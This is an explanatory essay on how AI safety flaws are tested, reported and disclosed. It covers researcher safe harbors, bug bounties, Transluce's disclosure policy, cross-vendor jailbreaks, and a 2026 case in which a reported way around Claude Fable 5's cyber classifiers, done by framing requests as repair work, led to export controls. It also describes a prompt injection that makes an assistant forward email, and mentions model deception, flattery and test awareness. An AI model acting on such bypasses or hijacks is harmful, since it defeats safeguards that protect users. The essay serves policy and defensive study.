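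A developer that offers a safe harbor can give up its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Longpre and colleagues therefore limit the legal promise they propose to civil lawsuits. They note that in some places asking a model for certain kinds of content can be illegal, especially if the model makes images or video. They recommend that governments publish clear guidelines and, where appropriate, protect people who responsibly test for illegal output. A legislature could write this protection into law, or prosecutors could announce a policy like the one for security research. A law would be more reliable, since a later administration can withdraw a policy.

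In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with the same problem. The amendment would let ministers authorize particular AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models can produce abuse images. A tester would need permission before she starts, whereas the safe harbor proposal would let a court judge her conduct later. Advance permission makes sense for material this harmful, because otherwise anyone caught with it could claim to have been testing a model. But it doesn't help independent researchers whom the government hasn't authorized.

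### What companies and governments have done since

In June 2024, three members of the original group took their case to policymakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had done nothing comparable for people who test AI safety.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a private company, announced the closest thing to an industry standard, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. HackerOne customers that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to sue over it, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work.

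The framework fixes one of the main faults that Longpre and colleagues found in 2024. HackerOne's guide to the rules, *Safe Harbor*, says an organization shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith. If it disagrees with the researcher, both should look to accepted practice. The organization also can't withdraw the protection retroactively. The framework explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures as well as traditional security research.

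HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default for new customers, but they have to opt in to the AI safe harbor. It lets a company protect testers only on AI systems the company owns or controls. If a shop builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, the shop can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't stop OpenAI from closing her account. HackerOne's announcement and guide don't describe an independent appeal process for account bans, so the framework implements much more of the proposal's legal half than its technical half. HackerOne listed Anthropic among its customers when it announced the framework but didn't name any company that had adopted it.

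In January 2026, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still kept fairly tight control over outside testing. OpenAI chose members of its red-teaming network from applicants and decided which projects to offer them. Some members worked as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI had a separate program for researchers studying safety and misuse.

Anthropic's disclosure policy protected people who tested its systems only to find and report flaws. Testers could do only what was needed to prove that a flaw existed. The company said it supported their right to publish but wanted to coordinate the timing. These conditions suit someone who finds a single security hole better than someone who must send thousands of harmful requests to measure how often a safeguard fails.

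In October 2026, Business Standard reported that Anthropic would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from November 12. The ban applies only in extreme cases, and Anthropic said it didn't cover research. Without those limits, it could have caused new trouble for testers, since spending hours provoking a model might look like abuse.

US copyright law may also change. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted petitions for the next round of section 1201 exemptions until August 24, 2026, and published its proposed rulemaking on October 28. The round covers the three years from October 2027. An exemption for AI research would remove the remaining doubt about section 1201, but it wouldn't stop a company from suing under another law or closing a researcher's account.

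## Which failures to report, and to whom: OpenAI's bounty and Transluce's policy

A researcher who gets past a safeguard has to decide whether to tell the developer, the public or both, and how long to wait in between. Computer security has two customs for this. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the developer first and the public after an agreed or fixed delay, so that the developer can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. In a bug bounty, the developer also pays outsiders to report the kinds of flaw it lists. Both customs developed to handle mistakes in code, which a programmer can usually find and correct.

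Many failures of language models aren't like that. In 2026, OpenAI and Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, each tried to separate the failures that suit the old customs from those that don't. OpenAI did this in its March announcement of a Safety Bug Bounty, and Transluce did it in a disclosure policy dated August.

### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI has run a bounty for security flaws since April 2023. At first it asked people to report problems with the model's behavior on a separate form, explaining that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). By the time OpenAI opened its safety program, the security program had paid for 409 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

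The safety program covers part of what the security program left out. Most of it concerns agents, meaning products that can browse the web, send messages or take other actions for a user (OpenAI, 2026). It mainly covers prompt injection that hijacks someone's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data. OpenAI also pays for reports that one of its agents does something forbidden at scale on OpenAI's own website, or does anything else that could plausibly cause material harm. The program also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, including bans.

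A prompt injection must work at least half the time to earn a reward. At that rate OpenAI's staff can check a report quickly, since five independent tries have a 97% chance of at least one success. The threshold excludes an attack that works only 1% of the time, which could take hundreds of tries to confirm. But a thief who aimed that attack at 10,000 people could expect to hijack about 100 of their agents.

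The reward for leaked reasoning protects OpenAI more than its users. Someone who gets a model's hidden reasoning in her own chat, as some o1 users tried to do in 2024, exposes what the company regards as a trade secret without hijacking anyone's account.

OpenAI's bounty excludes jailbreaks. The company gives the mild examples of a model that uses rude language and one that returns information anyone could easily find with a search engine, but the exclusion seems to be wider than that. A jailbreak that got detailed help with breaking into a hospital's computers would apparently also earn nothing unless OpenAI made an exception. The company considers exceptions case by case if a flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", meaning a specific fix. For certain dangers, it runs private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. Past campaigns covered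 biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

The safety program also pays much less. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, put its top reward at $7,500. OpenAI had already raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards again. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses for well-written reports and returning researchers. Freelancers therefore have a strong financial reason to look for security flaws in OpenAI's software rather than harmful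 behavior in its models. OpenAI also tests for harmful behavior with its own staff and a network of chosen outsiders, so the difference in rewards doesn't measure how much it cares about that behavior.

### What Google, Microsoft and Anthropic pay for

Other large developers also exclude most jailbreaks from their public bounties. Google's first rewards for flaws in generative AI covered prompt injections that secretly change a victim's account, but not jailbreaks carried out "in your own session" (Google, 2023).

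A year later, Google employees Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained why in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the person who typed it, which makes the harm to users hard to judge. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, so if two people send in jailbreaks that differ by a few sentences, somebody has to decide whether the second is new. The number of possible jailbreaks may also be infinite, in which case Google could never get rid of them all.

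Brown and Jaycox admitted that jailbreaks do real damage and that researchers kept asking Google to pay for them. They also said that reports about language models are hard to check, even when they are well written and include a video. If staff can't reproduce a failure, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens once in a hundred tries. In its first year the program received over 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to change something. That was close to the rate for Google's bounties in general, so the reports that met the rules were no less useful than ordinary ones.

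Google kept the exclusion in October 2025, when it set up a separate bounty for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the company wants people to report bad content through its products' feedback tools. Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini. News reports disagree about whether prompt injection qualifies. SecurityWeek lists it among the exclusions, but TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it among the flaws that Google pays for. Both could be right if Google still follows its 2023 rule that planted text qualifies when it harms someone else.

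Microsoft also rates a flaw that lets someone manipulate a model's replies by the security damage that results, and it assesses harmful content separately. Its bounty program for Copilot assistants pays up to $8,000 for this kind of manipulation and nothing for the least severe cases, though staff will look at any report. In February 2025, SecurityWeek reported that critical flaws in Copilot could earn up to $30,000.

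Anthropic runs two bounty programs. In the public one, whose rules date from May 2026, Anthropic pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code, and asks people to email jailbreaks to a different address. The private one covers only jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. The top reward was $15,000 when Anthropic first offered one for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, and rose to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* in May 2025.

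Anthropic avoids some of the trouble Google described by choosing such a narrow target. Its staff don't have to guess how much harm a jailbreak could do, because they can grade how accurate and detailed the answers to the set questions are. Few people will find a universal jailbreak, so the staff have fewer near-copies to compare. The company still pays nothing for most other jailbreaks.

A tester can sometimes sell a jailbreak to someone other than the model's developer. 0DIN, a bounty founded by Mozilla, covers jailbreaks of many companies' models. Its exclusions include jailbreaks about illegal drugs for several of those models.

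### Transluce's test for a security vulnerability

Transluce has to decide when to publish what its own testers find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws. A security vulnerability is a reproducible flaw that meets three conditions:

1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious people could reasonably use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
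3. A specific technical fix exists, and making it is feasible.

Traditional security holes generally meet these conditions. Transluce also includes a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards, the most severe and least disputed. Examples are weaknesses that let people get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and universal jailbreaks that people could use for such purposes.

Most other problems with a model's conduct count as behavioral flaws, including flattering, manipulating, or deceiving users, responding badly to people in mental distress, and writing hate speech. The category also includes a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, which can make test results misleading.

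Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is already publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of notifying the developer. It will wait longer only if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem and the two agree on a delay.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give any notice of behavioral flaws. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the developer is likely to make the fix in a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would protect or harm the public.

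The policy has five exceptions. Transluce may withhold information that would do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make a chemical weapon, and it may give the developer more detail than it gives the public. It may keep some of its test prompts private, because a developer that had all of them could block those exact prompts and appear to have solved the wider problem. It may remove personal information, and it may sign a confidentiality agreement to get special access to a system, in which case it promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

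Canadian government guidance from ISED, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, similarly recommends "selective disclosure", or holding back details that could enable misuse or spoil a test.

The remaining exception lets Transluce give no advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to protect testers, since those that don't may first learn of their flaws when the findings are published. It also protects Transluce, because a hostile company could use the notice period to threaten a lawsuit or close accounts.

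But if Transluce published a way to steal users' data without warning the company, the users would suffer for retaliation they had no part in. Transluce says only that it "may" withhold notice, so it could still warn a hostile company about such a dangerous flaw.

### When advance notice helps

Suppose a tester finds that a hidden line on a web page can make an assistant forward its user's email to a stranger. The developer could fix this by making the assistant ask for permission before it sends anything. If the tester publishes the attack today, thieves can use it until the developer makes that change. Waiting a few weeks may prevent this, but it also carries a risk, since a thief may already know the trick and users won't know to protect themselves. A quick repair keeps that risk small.

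Now suppose she finds that a chatbot tends to agree with people who have delusions. No line of code causes this, and the developer might have to retrain the model without knowing whether that would fix the problem. Criminals would gain little from reading about it, but worried families could use the information immediately. Keeping it secret for 60 days would therefore mostly protect the developer from embarrassment.

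An ordinary jailbreak is somewhere in between. The developer can often block the exact prompt in a report, but an attacker can reword it, so the report may do little more than remove one example. OpenAI and Transluce both use this reasoning when they ask whether a flaw has a discrete remedy or a specific fix.

But OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injection, which has no complete fix either, so the lack of one can't fully explain what the bounties leave out. Developers can limit the damage from a particular prompt injection by restricting what an agent may do. They also have a victim to protect from the attacker, whereas a person who jailbreaks a chatbot into being rude is the only one exposed to the rudeness.

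Transluce's policy has a similar difficulty with universal jailbreaks. It counts them as security vulnerabilities, a category it limits to problems with a specific fix, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The policy makes sense if a "fix" only has to stop one universal jailbreak, perhaps by training a filter to recognize it. If a fix had to prevent all of them, no universal jailbreak would qualify as a security vulnerability.

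A flaw that nobody can fix isn't always safe to publish. A developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If one of those models gave usable instructions for a biological weapon, neither waiting 60 days nor publishing the prompt would help. Transluce says it might withhold the details of flaws in such models from the public altogether.

### Jailbreaks that the developer should hear about first

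Severe jailbreaks are worth reporting privately even when the developer can only partly fix them. Blocking a weapons jailbreak for a few months may be enough to stop someone who lacks the skill to find another. The developer can also search past conversations for people who used it. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* describes ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard under which developers should plan for flaws that are hard to fix, so even a developer that can't fix a jailbreak should have a way to act on the report.

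Anthropic and OpenAI invite reports of some severe jailbreaks through private programs. People outside Anthropic's program can use the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* to submit a universal jailbreak that gets information about biological threats.

These private arrangements can restrict what a tester says afterward. Participants in Anthropic's program sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also can't describe the filters or publish the test questions. Keeping the answers secret is easy to defend, because a published answer could help someone make a weapon. A permanent ban on reporting that a safeguard once failed is harder to justify, because the public could learn something about the product from such a report without attackers learning how to bypass its safeguards.

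Google, by contrast, says it doesn't try to control what researchers publish about the flaws it pays for. Brown and Jaycox wrote that "we buy bugs, not silence", though researchers must give Google time to fix a flaw if they want a reward. But Google excludes jailbreaks, so its promise mainly covers flaws that it can expect to repair.

### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

The same jailbreak often works on several models, so a tester who reports it to only one developer may leave the others exposed. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two such jailbreaks. The center, sponsored by a US government agency, passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned and then publishes them.

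Two people had each reported a jailbreak. One of the jailbreaks worked on eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, with almost identical wording. The CERT Coordination Center notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published on April 25, so the companies had 17 to 50 days to respond.

The center says various companies changed their products to stop the jailbreak. But its page lists seven companies as notified and includes a statement from only one, DeepSeek, so outsiders can't tell from the page what most of them did.

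DeepSeek disputed that the report described a vulnerability. It told the CERT Coordination Center that this was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and that the model had made up the supposedly secret system prompt in the report.

The disagreement is partly about what a word means. DeepSeek seems to have used it to mean a fault in how a system is built, and few jailbreaks reveal one. The center used it to mean a weakness that an attacker can exploit, which would cover almost any working jailbreak. Transluce's definition is narrower than the center's because it also requires serious harm and a feasible fix.

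None of these definitions determines whether to tell the developer. DeepSeek rejected the label but still had some use for the report, since it thanked the center and said it would keep improving its safeguards. The center considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own and was more concerned that one method could get past so many companies' safeguards.

Transluce says it may alert other developers if it reasonably believes that a security vulnerability affects their systems too. In its public bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The secrecy rule in its private program is stricter and, as written, seems to require participants to get Anthropic's consent before warning Google about a universal jailbreak that also worked on Gemini.

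### When users may be safer knowing at once

People can't avoid a dangerous chatbot if testers tell only the company about it. A parent might want to know right away that a chatbot has sexual conversations with children. Transluce lists the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioral flaw, and it publishes early partly because the public may then choose safer products. Publicity also puts pressure on a developer that has no plans to fix the problem.

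A private report doesn't guarantee a fix. Alt Security, a cybersecurity company, found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that fixes were available for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, while many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have hurried the repairs, or Alt Security may have waited for a fix before making each flaw public.

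Some behavioral flaws have quick remedies, and a developer might reasonably ask for a few days to apply one. Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat's conversations within weeks of the chatbot's release, after users published its threats and insults. If a tester had found the problem first and warned Microsoft a few days before publishing, some of those users might have been spared. The argument for immediate publication is therefore strongest when the flaw would take months to fix and knowing about it doesn't help anyone exploit it.

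### The 2025 proposal for standard reports and a coordination center

Even a willing tester may not know what to put in a report or where to send it. In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a common system in the paper *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They included Longpre, who had led the safe harbor proposal a year earlier. The system would have a standard report form, programs at each developer to receive reports, and a central office to pass them on.

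In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarize what the form would contain. A tester would name the system, record when the failure occurred, describe it, explain how to reproduce it and identify the policy it broke. Tags would help the developer decide which reports to handle first. If the flaw is in the model's output, the tester should also measure how often it appears.

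That last item could help with the problem Google described. Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot gave a dangerous drug dose in 7 of 200 replies to the same question, a rate of 3.5%. Staff who asked the question five times and saw nothing wrong would know not to reject the report for that reason. If the tester's estimate was right and the replies were independent, asking 100 times would give them about a 97% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

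Longpre and Appel want developers to accept these reports through a system that lets testers report anonymously and then keep talking to the developer while it reproduces and repairs the flaw. Many companies provide only an email address, which isn't enough for this. Longpre and Appel also want developers to offer a safe harbor and to extend their bounties from security to safety and trustworthiness. OpenAI's safety program covers part of this wider scope, but it excludes jailbreaks, which are much of what these researchers study.

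A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could act on it, which might include the company that trained the model, the businesses that built products on it, and the websites that host copies. A tester usually can't identify them all, because companies often don't say which model a product uses. The CERT Coordination Center did this for the two jailbreaks in 2025, so the idea is plausible.

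Sending a report to more people also makes a leak more likely, and a single leaked jailbreak could work against many products. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that a flaw shared by several models carries a greater risk of being disclosed before it is fixed. The center would have to decide how much detail each recipient needed, and it would become an attractive target for thieves. Wide distribution is much easier to justify for a flaw such as bias or flattery, where a leak would do little damage.

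### How long testers should wait

Independent testers should now settle these questions in advance under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 is that evaluators publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce wrote its own policy to meet it.

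Publishing the policy first makes it harder for an evaluator to favor a particular company later, because outsiders can compare what the evaluator did with what it promised. But Transluce's requirement includes no deadline or list of flaws, so evaluators with very different policies may all be able to comply.

Transluce's 60 days is shorter than the 90 that security researchers have commonly allowed. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the limit for flaws that Anthropic finds in other organizations' software from 90 days to 30 if they are severe and 45 if they are not, starting on January 1, 2027. If someone is already exploiting a flaw, the limit remains seven days. Anthropic will allow more time when a repair is unusually difficult, for example in software that runs critical infrastructure.

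Anthropic argues that the 90-day custom assumed that people would write repairs at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. AI has weakened both assumptions, because models can now help write repairs, and a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to turn up when somebody runs another.

The second half of this argument may also apply to jailbreaks, since FAR.AI and others already use software to search for them. If criminals can run similar searches, a universal jailbreak may not stay secret for 60 days. The first half applies less well, because a model that can write a patch for ordinary software can't necessarily make another model refuse the right requests. A shorter deadline could therefore make a jailbreak public before the developer has a defense ready.

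Anthropic doesn't give the people who test its own systems a comparable deadline. It asks them in its public bounty rules not to disclose a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may, but the rules set no date for that confirmation. They also refer testers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines.

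## The Claude Fable 5 bypass report and the export controls of June 2026

Disclosure policies usually address two audiences, the developer and the public. In June 2026, a report of a flaw in Claude Fable 5 also reached the White House. About a day later, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the controls as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

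### The launch on June 9

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. It had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking to give to everyone, so the public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

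The other version, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use its models to find and fix flaws in important software.

Outsiders in a bounty program had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Another tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. Anthropic still expected that some universal jailbreaks might remain. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could catch people before they used them widely.

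According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about Fable 5's launch date several times and heard no objection. A presidential order of June 2 had called for a voluntary system in which developers show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Multiple sources told Fox Business that officials had made it clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of that order.

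### How Amazon's report reached the White House

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing members. Its researchers tested Fable 5 soon after the launch and found that the model would help them find software weaknesses if they presented the task as ordinary repair work. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a weakness.

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the flaw, as the usual disclosure norms require. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

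Cai and Haslett (2026) give a different version in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, based on a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who told them the company was responding to a government request for feedback. That would be easier to defend than volunteering a partner's flaw to officials. In both versions, officials heard about the flaw two days after the launch, before Anthropic had fixed it.

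Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic disputes this. It understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and it found nothing in the report that required Mythos 5's special abilities.

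### The deadline and the letter

Officials say they spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with officials that day. According to Cai and Haslett, he argued that a bypass for one specific task was much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. He didn't convince Bessent or Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director. A White House official said the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof".

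At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

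The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. The legal basis is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog asks whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad types a prompt and gets a reply. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

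### The government's reasons

Officials haven't published their evidence. A White House spokesperson told The Atlantic that the jailbreak was "very serious" but that the details were classified (*The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*). Officials' public statements still support a reasonable argument for acting quickly.

The argument starts from Anthropic's own warnings about the underlying model. If that model was too dangerous for the public, only the safeguards made Fable 5 acceptable, and a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted had found a way around them within two days. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his account that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw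 the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused.

Officials also had to decide before anyone knew how far the bypass extended. Amazon's researchers had tried it on code with known or planted flaws, so their tests couldn't show whether it would also find unknown flaws in the software of a bank or power company. If it did, attackers might use it while Anthropic and the government argued. Anthropic could restore a model after a few weeks, whereas a successful attack on a power grid would be irreversible. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made a similar case in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead* (Seth, 2026), saying that the government wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure in the US and allied countries.

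The government may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organizations beyond the 111 the administration had approved, and officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The news outlet Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

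In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members of Congress asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

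The case for the controls depends largely on whether the bypass gave people abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration.

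Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. But Alex Stamos, the chief security officer at the coding company Corridor, agreed that other models could already find this kind of flaw. The public evidence therefore supports a brief investigation better than withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people, though the classified evidence might be stronger.

People also disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the controls. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios they would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or paused access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Both sources could be describing the same conversation, since officials who wanted the model taken offline within 90 minutes might have taken any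 argument as a refusal.

The Atlantic's article points to the administration's long-running quarrels with Anthropic and says it is hard to imagine the administration treating another major AI company this way. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a contract dispute. Sacks denied that those disputes were connected to the controls.

### Moussouris's criticism

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Moussouris helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

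Anthropic treated the finding as a minor bypass, but Moussouris denied that it was a bypass. In her view, Amazon's researchers had asked for help finding flaws, fixing them and testing the repairs, as defenders do every day. The researchers also needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into usable test scripts.

Her description differs slightly from Anthropic's, which mentions code demonstrating an exploit, though both may refer to the same thing. Defenders often test a repair by trying the attack and checking that it fails, so a script written as a test may also work as an attack on an unrepaired system. This supports her claim that defenders need such output, but it also means the output isn't harmless.

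Moussouris argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. US export controls also can't stop criminals from using foreign or freely downloadable models, and she expected those to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

Moussouris had seen export controls cause similar trouble. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She served in the US group that spent years renegotiating the rules and won exemptions for defensive work.

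The comparison is good because security teams often work across borders and usually obey export rules, while criminals don't obey them. Danny Jenkins, the head of the security company ThreatLocker, made the same point to Herrera and Nolan. Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls.

The immediate harm to defenders was probably small, because they had used the new models for only three days and Anthropic's other models remained available. The longer-term harm could be greater if developers respond by blocking more defensive work, or if security teams stop relying on a tool that could suddenly become unavailable.

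### The return of Fable 5 on July 1

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop other techniques. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

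This outcome partly confirms what Moussouris predicted. Anthropic managed to block the behavior, but the change also hindered legitimate programmers. The security benefit is hard to see, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The change makes more sense as a wider margin of safety around Fable 5's greater abilities than as a way to keep this information from attackers.

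According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, the government's need to act within hours is harder to explain. But CAISI may have reached that view only after the two weeks of joint work that followed.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and will quickly notify officials when someone finds a significant jailbreak. The law firm Steptoe describes such promises as conditions of Fable 5's return, while Anthropic presents them as an expansion of nearly two years of cooperation.

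### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic said the dispute had exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak lets someone do beyond what other available tools allow.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
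- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Amazon's finding would get a mixed score. Capability gain would be low if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Ease of weaponization would probably be low to moderate, since Moussouris said the researchers had to do several steps by hand. Discoverability would be high, because the requests were so ordinary that a programmer might make them by accident. Breadth is the hardest to score, since Amazon's researchers used the same approach on many pieces of code but got only one kind of help.

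Anthropic's outline doesn't specify how to combine the four scores. Adding them could make an easily found but harmless trick look fairly serious, while multiplying them would keep its total low. The outline also doesn't specify who assigns the scores. In June, Anthropic would have scored Amazon's finding low on capability gain, and officials who believed it unlocked Mythos would have scored it high. A common scale would at least have shown them where they disagreed.

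### Pliny the Liberator's silence in July

A tester known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch. He posted examples about cybersecurity and chemistry, along with what he described as the model's system prompt. Anthropic said the examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

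His posts don't seem to have caused the export controls. Anthropic understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak, and the news reports trace it to Amazon. The private report therefore had much greater consequences than the public one, although private reporting is usually considered the safer way to disclose.

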